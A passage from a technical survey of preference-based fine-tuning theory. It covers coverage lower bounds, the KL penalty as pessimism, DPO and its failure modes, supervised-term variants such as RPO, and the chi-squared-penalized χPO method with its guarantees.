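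Theorem 2.2 states that for any estimator, the worst case over targets is at least of order

$$\mathbb E\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_1\ \gtrsim\ d\sqrt{\frac{C(R)}{n}},\qquad \mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\ \gtrsim\ \min\left\{\frac{C(R)}{n},\frac1{d^2}\right\}.$$

In an example with ten responses and $R=7$, the base policy gives one response 99.2% of the time and each of the others 0.09% of the time, while the target gives all ten about equally often. In a log of 100,000 pairs, over 98% compare the common response with itself, and each rare response is compared with the common one only about 180 times. The error in each rare response's parameter is therefore of order $\sqrt{e^R/n}$. Adding up $d$ such errors gives the factor $d$ in the first bound. The KL divergence averages the squared errors, so the second bound has no factor $d$.

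The bound's dependence on $d$ changes with how distance is measured. For the $p$-norm with $p>1$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d\,C_p(R)/n}$, but $C_p(R)$ is of order $e^{2^{1-1/p}R}/d$, so $d$ cancels. In this case, the worst base policy makes just one response very rare, so only one parameter is hard to estimate.

Collecting new data can avoid these limits, which no amount of pessimism can do. Kim and colleagues analysed an on-policy version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round the current policy generates new pairs, raters label them, and the learner updates the policy. Responses that the base policy rarely gave become more common after the first update, so later comparisons are more informative. In the example, each response would be compared with a different one in 18% of pairs drawn from the target,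 whereas a rare response would be in about 0.18% of such comparisons under the base policy.

With rewards of bounded size, reaching a parameter error of $\varepsilon$ takes the following numbers of comparisons, leaving out constants and some logarithms:

| Source of the pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Base policy only | at least $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Current policy, in rounds | at most the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$ |

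When the log is fixed, poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy. With on-policy sampling, it mainly increases the number needed at the start. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give about 110,000 comparisons offline and about 4,900 on-policy. However, the theorem's condition on the size of each round includes a factor of at least 280,000 for ten responses. The proven advantage therefore applies only when coverage is extremely poor and the developer wants a very accurate policy. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of about $d$.

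Kim and colleagues also tested the two approaches on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with preference labels from a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% with offline DPO and to 45.4% with three rounds of on-policy DPO. The on-policy learner received new labels in every round, while the offline learner made three passes over one dataset, so some of the difference may come from more data.

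A developer can also improve coverage by choosing pairs deliberately. A third method draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a set of pairs designed before training. This removes $C(R)$ from the bound, and two rounds are enough. The exponential effect of poor coverage therefore comes from relying on what the base policy generates.

### The gap in the reward range

The upper and lower bounds for pessimism differ most in the factor $\kappa=1/\gamma$, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It appears in the upper bounds of both Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, but not in their lower bounds, which use problems with small reward gaps.

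A small change to the first construction shows that part of this factor is unavoidable. The modified version has a single context and raises the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ by $G$, but still compares them only with $a_3$. Both now beat $a_3$ almost every time, so the log contains little evidence about which of them is better. Each comparison of $a_1$ with $a_3$ adds at most $2\sigma'(G)\Delta^2$ to the divergence, instead of $\Delta^2/2$. The unavoidable loss grows by a factor of $1/\big(2\sqrt{\sigma'(G)}\big)$, or about $\tfrac12\sqrt\kappa$, whereas the upper bound grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

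For a gap of 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. Every learner then needs at least about 5,500 times as many comparisons as it would if the logged pairs were evenly matched, but the upper bound guarantees success only with 30 million times as many. In the large-sample theory of maximum likelihood, the squared error contains only one factor of $\kappa$, which suggests that the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Either way, the difficulty comes from one-sided comparisons. If the log compared $a_1$ directly with $a_2$, their distance from $a_3$ would not matter.

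More recent bounds still contain exponential factors. In the June 2026 bound of Ren and Xie, one constant is half the smallest value of the logistic function's slope, $\sigma'$, over the possible differences in total reward. For a 20-step task this is about $10^{-9}$. Exponential factors also appear when the learner chooses the comparisons. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the leading terms of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most $1/(8\sigma'(B))$, where $B$ is the largest reward gap. This limit is 1.2 for $B=2$, 19 for $B=5$ and about 2,750 for $B=10$.

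*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves a limit on every policy that learns from at most $M$ compared pairs and stays within a given KL divergence of a base policy that carries no information about the rewards. The proof covers noiseless preferences as well as Bradley–Terry ones, so label noise is not the only obstacle.

### Why the bounds do not single out pessimism

A minimax lower bound applies to every method, so it cannot show that pessimism is the only optimal one. On the hard problems of Zhu and colleagues, the greedy policy does better in the worst case than the pessimistic policy. The table shows the approximate expected loss per context in the example with a million comparisons. The pessimistic learner ranks the responses in each context by 95% lower confidence bounds on their rewards relative to $a_3$.

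| Learner | $a_1$ is worse than $a_2$ | $a_1$ is better than $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0077 | 0.0077 |
| Pessimistic | 0.0006 | 0.024 |

The pessimistic learner usually rejects $a_1$ because $a_1$ has fewer comparisons, which is a mistake whenever $a_1$ is the better response. The greedy learner wrongly rejects $a_1$ as often as it wrongly chooses it.

Pessimism's advantage appears on other problems where the log covers the best policy equally well. In the earlier example with four responses and one misleading comparison, the best policy's coefficient is close to 1, yet the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.26 however large the log is. The pessimistic upper bound rules out such failures, given a suitable reference. This advantage depends on judging learners only on problems where the log covers a good policy. Without that restriction, greedy and optimistic rules are minimax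 optimal too, as Xiao and colleagues showed for numerical rewards.

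## The KL penalty and the supervised term as forms of pessimism (2023 to 2024)

Developers of language models have mostly maximized the estimated reward minus a KL penalty, rather than using ellipsoids or games against a worst-case reward function. In 2023 and 2024, theorists disagreed over whether this penalty already makes the learner pessimistic and, if not, whether a small addition could.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

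For a reward function $r$ and a weight $\beta>0$, the KL-penalized objective is

$$J_{\beta,r}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The KL penalty is zero if the policy matches the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it rises as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference.

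The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},\qquad Z_r(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, substitute $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$ into the objective. For each context, this gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z_r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

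Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$.

### Direct preference optimization

A developer can approximate $\pi_r$ by fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, as the InstructGPT team did. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the same substitution in the other direction. Any policy $\pi$ with the same support as the reference is the optimum for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, known as its *implicit reward*. The term $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from reward differences, which are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Putting implicit rewards into the average negative log-likelihood gives the DPO loss:

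$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Minimizing the DPO loss fits a policy, rather than a reward function, by maximum likelihood. It needs no sampling from the policy, which makes it much simpler than reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO behaves on responses unlike those in the log. They also asked whether a slight decline in performance during training was a sign of overoptimization.

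### How the penalty resembles pessimism

Zhu and colleagues argued that their analysis of pessimism gives a rationale for InstructGPT's regularization, which keeps the policy within the coverage of the original model's data. This is plausible when the reference policy generated the logged responses. Responses it rarely produces are then rare in the log, so their rewards are uncertain, and the KL penalty discourages the learned policy from producing them.

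The South African example shows how much protection this offers. Suppose the reference policy gives the long answer 50% of the time, the bare name 49%, and "Jacob Zuma" 1%. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The reward model has the first two right, but after one misleading comparison it gives "Jacob Zuma" a 6. The optimal policy under the estimated reward is then:

| Weight $\beta$ | Long answer | Bare name | "Jacob Zuma" | True value |
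|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 15% | 45% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 57% | 34% | 8% | 1.49 |
| 4 | 55% | 42% | 3% | 1.52 |
| Very large | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.49 |

A large enough $\beta$ prevents this failure. But no $\beta$ raises the policy's true value much above 1.52, barely better than the reference policy, because the same weight limits how far the policy can shift toward either "Jacob Zuma" or the long answer. A learner with separate error bars for each response could choose the long answer every time and achieve a true value of 2, since the log has plenty of evidence for that answer.

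The penalty is also a poor measure of uncertainty. Always giving a response that the reference gives with probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$. If $p$ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the penalty only doubles, from $6.9\beta$ to $13.8\beta$. But the logged data contains a thousand times fewer examples of the response, so the standard error of its reward grows by a factor of about 32. Unlike a confidence interval, the penalty doesn't shrink as more data is logged, unless the developer lowers $\beta$.

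### What DPO and reinforcement learning require of the log

Xiong and colleagues argued informally that DPO converges to the best policy only if an infinite log covers the whole space of prompts and responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) made this coverage requirement precise and compared it with the requirement for reinforcement learning.

Their counterexample for DPO uses only three responses. If the reference policy never outputs "Jacob Zuma", every logged comparison is between the long answer and the bare name. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses. A policy can output "Jacob Zuma" 90% of the time and still have the lowest possible loss, provided it splits the other 10% between them in the right ratio.

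Song and colleagues showed that the failure remains even if the implicit rewards themselves, and not only the gap between them, are nearly right on the logged responses. Suppose the constant in the true rewards is set so that $Z_{r^*}=1$, and both implicit rewards are too low by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The probabilities of the two logged responses then add up to $\exp(-\varepsilon/\beta)$, and the remaining probability goes to "Jacob Zuma". With $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, "Jacob Zuma" has a probability of 63%.

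Since the reference never gives this response, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is $-\infty$. These infinite values are somewhat artificial, because a language model gives every response some positive probability, which makes its divergence finite. The loss in expected reward is also never more than the reward range. The underlying problem is still real, because the DPO loss applies the KL penalty only through logged responses and does not measure how much probability has moved to other responses.

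DPO has a guarantee if the reference policy gives every response positive probability. Let $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ be the largest density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all policies, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. DPO's shortfall on the penalized objective is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt\varepsilon$. But $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the reciprocal of the probability of the reference policy's rarest response, so the bound is useless for long texts.

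Reinforcement learning gets a better guarantee if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy has a penalized value of at least $-R'$ under the estimated reward, because it pays no penalty. The learned policy must do at least as well, and its reward is at most $R'$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The log then only has to cover policies within this distance of the reference. The largest density ratio among these policies, which never exceeds $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, replaces it in the bound.

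Song and colleagues call this kind of reinforcement learning "online" because it samples from the current policy during training, but it collects no new human comparisons, so it is offline in the usual sense. They also acknowledge that it would fail on the same three-response example if the reward model could give "Jacob Zuma" an unlimited score. Its advantage over DPO therefore depends on bounded rewards as well as sampling. Developers routinely clip or normalize reward model scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

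Even the better guarantee requires more than single-policy coverage. If a policy gives a response half the time and the reference gives it once in a million times, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 6.2. Because a policy with a modest divergence can have such a large density ratio, Song and colleagues conjectured that KL-penalized reinforcement learning cannot achieve a meaningful guarantee from single-policy coverage alone.

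HyPO, a hybrid method, adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy. On Reddit summarization, with three training runs per method and GPT-4 judging the summaries, the results were as follows:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
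| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that DPO implicitly includes the KL constraint through the reference model. These measurements suggest that the constraint is loose in practice. HyPO still had a lower win rate than those published for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a chat task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HyPO scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn answers, and DPO scored 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before either kind of training.

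### Adding an explicit lower bound

The decomposition of suboptimality that Jin and colleagues used for logged rewards shows what the KL penalty leaves out. Let $q$ be the score that the learner maximizes, minus the KL penalty, and let $\hat\pi=\pi_q$ be the result. Applying the identity for the penalized optimum to $q$, Xiong and colleagues obtained

$$J_{\beta,r^*}(\pi^{\dagger})-J_{\beta,r^*}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi^{\dagger}}[r^*-q]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[q-r^*]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\dagger}\|\hat\pi).$$

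The second term is the error on the learned policy, which makes greedy learning fail. If $q$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, this term can still be large and positive. The KL penalty limits how far $\hat\pi$ can move toward overrated responses, but it does not turn their estimated rewards into lower bounds.

With linear rewards, the learner can instead set $q$ to the estimated reward minus the uncertainty penalty on each response, $f\,\|\phi(x,y)-v\|_{M^{-1}}$.

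As long as the confidence bounds hold, the second term is then no longer positive, once rewards are measured relative to $v$. What remains is at most

$$2f\,\mathbb E_{\pi^{\dagger}}\|\phi(x,y)-v\|_{M^{-1}}-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\dagger}\|\hat\pi),$$

which requires coverage of the comparator only. In this method the two penalties do separate jobs. The uncertainty penalty guards against errors in the reward, while the KL penalty is part of the goal. Xiong and colleagues justify it by the need for varied, natural text, noting that a model that maximized a safety reward alone might refuse to answer anything. Learning rates under this changed goal can be faster, which is a separate line of work.

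### From a worst-case reward to a supervised term

The uncertainty penalty needs fixed features, so it is hard to use with a large network. Three papers from May 2024 took another route. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues started from a game much like the one that Zhan and colleagues had suggested without a guarantee:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\big(J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

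Here $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the logged comparisons under $r$, and the learner measures rewards relative to the baseline $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. As in APPO, the inner minimum trades off lowering the estimated reward of $\pi$ against fitting the logged comparisons, and the weight $\eta$ sets the balance.

With $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and $\eta$ also of order $1/\sqrt n$, the solution satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

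$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2(C^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+4\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\dagger}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt n},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparator relative to the baseline. This is a single-policy guarantee in terms of true reward, with no KL penalty on the left-hand side. It contains $C^2$, where the bound for FREEHAND contains $C$, because the chosen $\eta$ does not depend on the coverage, which the developer doesn't know.

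To avoid solving the game directly, Liu and colleagues reduced it to a single loss in three steps.

*Exchanging the maximum and minimum.* The objective is concave in the policy. It is convex in the reward function, since rewards enter linearly except in $\mathcal L$, which is convex. If $\mathcal R$ is also a convex set, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, a minimax theorem allows the learner to choose the reward function first:

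$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\max_{\pi}\{\,\cdots\}.$$

The KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward function unique, so the policy found in the new order also solves the original game.

*Solving for the policy.* For a given $r$, the best policy is $\pi_r$, and the maximum of reward minus KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

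*Replacing the reward by its policy.* By the closed-form optimum,

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)=-\beta\log\pi_r(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The last term does not depend on $r$, so the learner can drop it. Since $\mathcal L(r)$ becomes the DPO loss, the whole problem is now

$$\min_{\pi}\Big\{-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

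The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. In this game, a reward function is pessimistic when no policy can beat the baseline by much. The term appears because the optimal policy for such a reward function gives the baseline's responses high probability.

The supervised term removes the ambiguity in the three-response example. If the only comparison is a win for the long answer over the bare name, DPO pushes the bare name's probability to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is split between the long answer and "Jacob Zuma". With the long answer as the baseline, the supervised term puts all the probability on it. Raising $\beta$ would not do this, because $\beta$ affects only the weight of each comparison in the DPO gradient, and the direction always depends on the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities.

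*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) likewise adjusts the maximum likelihood fit by the value of the best policy under the fitted reward. The adjustment has one sign for offline data, which makes the learner pessimistic, and the opposite sign for online data, which makes it optimistic. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) lists *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) as the third source of this approach.

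### Experiments with the supervised term

Liu and colleagues tested their method, RPO, on two models with about 7 billion parameters. One started from a version of Mistral and used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other started from a version of Gemma and used a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. RPO used the preferred responses as the baseline, so it added their log-probability to the DPO objective, with $\eta=0.005$. All other settings were the same as for DPO.

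| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

GPT-4 judged all three tests. RPO did better in each, but the differences are small. The head-to-head results use 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. On AlpacaEval, the Gemma models are practically tied.

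The team also found that preferred responses lost much less log-probability during training under RPO than under DPO, and took this as evidence of less overoptimization. But the supervised term directly rewards keeping that probability high, so we would expect this result whether or not the theory is right. Song and colleagues also argue that a decline can be desirable. In their example, three responses have features at equal steps along a line, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. If the log compares only the middle response with the worst one, a linear model fitted to it can still rank the unseen third response highest. If neighbouring rewards differ by $\beta$, the correct policy gives the best response 67% of the time, and the middle one, which the log marks as preferred, falls from a third to 24%. The correct ranking depends on the features. Without them, DPO may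 just as easily move probability to a bad response.

### A counterexample without convexity

Huang and colleagues objected to exchanging the maximum and minimum. The set of reward functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent is generally not convex, so the minimax theorem does not apply. They constructed a problem in which DPO with a supervised term fails even though the log covers a good policy.

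There are two equally likely contexts, four responses and only two candidate reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The true one is $r_1$. In the second context they are:

| Response | Probability under the reference | Reward under $r_1$ | Reward under $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

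In the first context, both functions assign a small reward $\zeta$ to $a_0$ and zero to everything else. The comparator always chooses $a_0$. Its density ratio is 2, so single-policy coverage is excellent.

The two functions differ only on $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the second context. In a large log of $n$ pairs, the chance that neither appears there is about 37%. (The paper uses a lower bound of 6%, for neither appearing in either context.) When neither appears in the second context, both functions fit the log equally well. The supervised term, with the reference as baseline, can't separate them either, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same probability under the reference. The two functions are therefore exactly tied, and the learner may pick $\pi_{r_2}$, the optimal policy for the wrong one.

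That policy favours $a_2$, which is worth nothing. In the second context, the ratio of its probabilities for $a_2$ and $a_0$ is

$$\frac{\pi_{r_2}(a_2)}{\pi_{r_2}(a_0)}=\frac{e^{1/(2\beta)}}{n},$$

which is at least 1 when $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$. For 10,000 comparisons, this threshold is about 0.054. At $\beta=0.03$, the policy gives $a_2$ more than 99.9% of the time. Throughout this range, the suboptimality is at least $1/16$, however large the log.

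A larger $\beta$ avoids this but keeps the policy too close to the reference in the first context, which causes a loss there. Huang and colleagues set $\zeta=\log2/(2\log n)$. For any $\beta$ above the threshold, the policy chooses $a_0$ at most two thirds of the time in that context, and the suboptimality is at least of order $1/\log n$. Going from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons only halves this bound, whereas a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ would reduce it a hundredfold.

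The original game avoids this problem. Its policy must do well under both $r_1$ and $r_2$, so it mostly gives $a_0$ in the second context when $\beta$ is small. A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, which values $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ at $1/2$ each. A learner that chose the reward function first would then choose that average, whose optimal policy also mostly gives $a_0$. With only two functions, the learner must choose one, and its policy does not account for the possibility that the other is true.

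The counterexample proves that the guarantee needs some condition like convexity, but it is weaker evidence about real language models. A large network may be able to represent something close to the average of two reward functions, although nobody has shown that training would find it. The problem also changes with $n$, since the rare responses become rarer as the log grows. Still, the log contains enough information to compete with the comparator, because Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty reduces the loss on this problem to order $1/\sqrt n$.

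## Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty (2024 to 2025)

The chi-squared penalty succeeds on the problem where the supervised term fails because, unlike the KL penalty, it grows with the uncertainty in a policy's estimated value. Huang and colleagues used this property to design χPO, which differs from DPO in one line of code. χPO needs only single-policy coverage and does not require the convexity condition.

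### A penalty that tracks the estimation error

Let $w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the density ratio between a policy and the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence* is half its average squared distance from 1:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w(x,y)-1)^2\big].$$

It has a simple relation to coverage. Define the coverage coefficient of a policy as the average density ratio over its own responses, rather than the largest ratio:

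$$C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}[w(x,y)]=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w(x,y)^2]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For a policy that draws 16 answers from the reference and returns the best, the largest ratio is 16, but the average is about 8.3.

Suppose the reference policy generated both responses in every logged pair independently. Let $g(x,y,y')$ be the error in an estimated reward gap, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square value on logged pairs. For any policy $\pi$, reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

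$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|g|=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)\,|g|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g^2]}=\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi)} .$$

The left side bounds the error in the policy's estimated advantage over the reference. For any $\beta>0$, the right side is in turn at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}=\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac\beta2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

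Only the first term on the right depends on the policy. The estimated advantage minus $\beta D_{\chi^2}$ is therefore a lower bound on the true advantage, up to a constant that doesn't affect how policies rank. A learner that maximizes this difference is pessimistic without constructing a confidence set.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio instead of the ratio itself, so it can stay small even when the uncertainty is large. For a policy that gives a one-in-a-million response half the time, the KL divergence is only 6.2, but $C_{\mathrm{av}}$ is about 250,000, which allows an error of up to $500\,\varepsilon$.

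### How far a response can rise above the reference

With only a chi-squared penalty, the best policy for a reward function $r$ has density ratios

$$w(x,y)=\max\Big\{0,\;1+\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\lambda(x)$ were below the lowest reward, every ratio would exceed 1 and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. For rewards between 0 and $R$, no ratio can therefore exceed $1+R/\beta$. Under the KL penalty, the ratio can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$.

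For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a response's probability can rise to at most 11 times its reference probability under the chi-squared penalty and about 22,000 times under the KL penalty. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the maximum reward to a response that the reference produces once in 100,000 times. The chi-squared penalty keeps its probability at or below 0.011%, but the KL penalty lets it reach 18% if the other responses have zero reward.

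In the South African example where "Jacob Zuma" has an estimated reward of 6, no KL weight raises the true value much above 1.52. With a chi-squared penalty and $\beta=0.55$, the policy gives the long answer 91% of the time and "Jacob Zuma" 9%, for a true value of 1.82, still below the 2 that separate error bars would achieve.

### From the penalty to χPO

A developer could fit a reward model and maximize its score minus the chi-squared penalty by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid the separate reward model, as DPO does. DPO relies on recovering the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from the policy that is optimal for it. Many penalties allow this. If the penalty is $\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(w)]$ for a convex function $f$, and the best policy gives every response positive probability, then

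$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\big(w(x,y)\big)+Z(x).$$

The chi-squared penalty fails the second condition because the maximum with zero sets the probability of poor responses to zero. In the South African example with $\beta=0.5$, the bare name has zero probability, and the policy would be the same if the bare name's reward were −100 instead of 1. The policy doesn't determine the reward gap, so the likelihood of the logged comparisons can't be written in terms of the policy.

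Adding a KL penalty solves the problem. The two penalties together correspond to

$$f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z,\qquad \phi(z)=f'(z)=z+\log z .$$

The *link function* $\phi$ falls to $-\infty$ as $z$ approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability. Substituting $r=\beta\phi(w)+Z$ into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the χPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}(\pi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(w(x_i,y_i^w))-\beta\phi(w(x_i,y_i^l))\big]\Big).$$

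DPO uses $\log z$ in place of $\phi(z)$. Clipping limits the implicit reward gap to between $-2R$ and $2R$. This stops extreme density ratios from dominating the loss and never changes the true gap, which is at most $R$ in size.

The logarithm dominates $\phi$ for small ratios, and the linear term dominates for large ones. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a response is as likely under the policy as under the reference. To raise its implicit reward by 1, DPO must multiply its probability by about 22,000, but χPO only by 8.8.

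Huang and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss still makes the learner pessimistic, even though the loss contains no explicit penalty. Every policy with positive probabilities maximizes the penalized objective for its own implicit reward, so fitting the policy to the comparisons estimates the reward and solves the penalized problem in one step.

The KL term makes the policy more conservative than it needs to be. With both penalties at equal weight, the best true value in the South African example is about 1.64 instead of 1.82. A developer can reduce this effect by using $z+\gamma\log z$ with a small positive $\gamma$, which has essentially the same guarantee.

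### The guarantee and the choice of β

Theorem 3.1 assumes that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the combined penalty. It also assumes that no policy in the class has an implicit reward gap larger than $V$, where $V\ge R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following then holds for every comparator at once, up to a universal constant:

$$J(\pi^{\dagger})-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi^{\dagger})\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\beta\,C_{\mathrm{av}}(\pi^{\dagger})\;+\;\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

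The first term is the error in estimating the comparator's value, the second is the penalty on the comparator, and the third is the loss that overoptimization can still cause. For the learned policy, the estimation error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{av}}(\hat\pi)}$, and the penalty subtracts $\tfrac\beta2C_{\mathrm{av}}(\hat\pi)$ up to a constant. The difference is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, however far $\hat\pi$ moves from the reference, so the bound does not depend on the learned policy's coverage.

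The proof wrongly assumes that the KL divergence is never larger than the chi-squared divergence. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives half the time, the KL divergence is 0.69 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.5. The correct inequality, which the paper gives elsewhere, is that the KL divergence is at most twice the chi-squared divergence. Using it changes only the constant in the second term.

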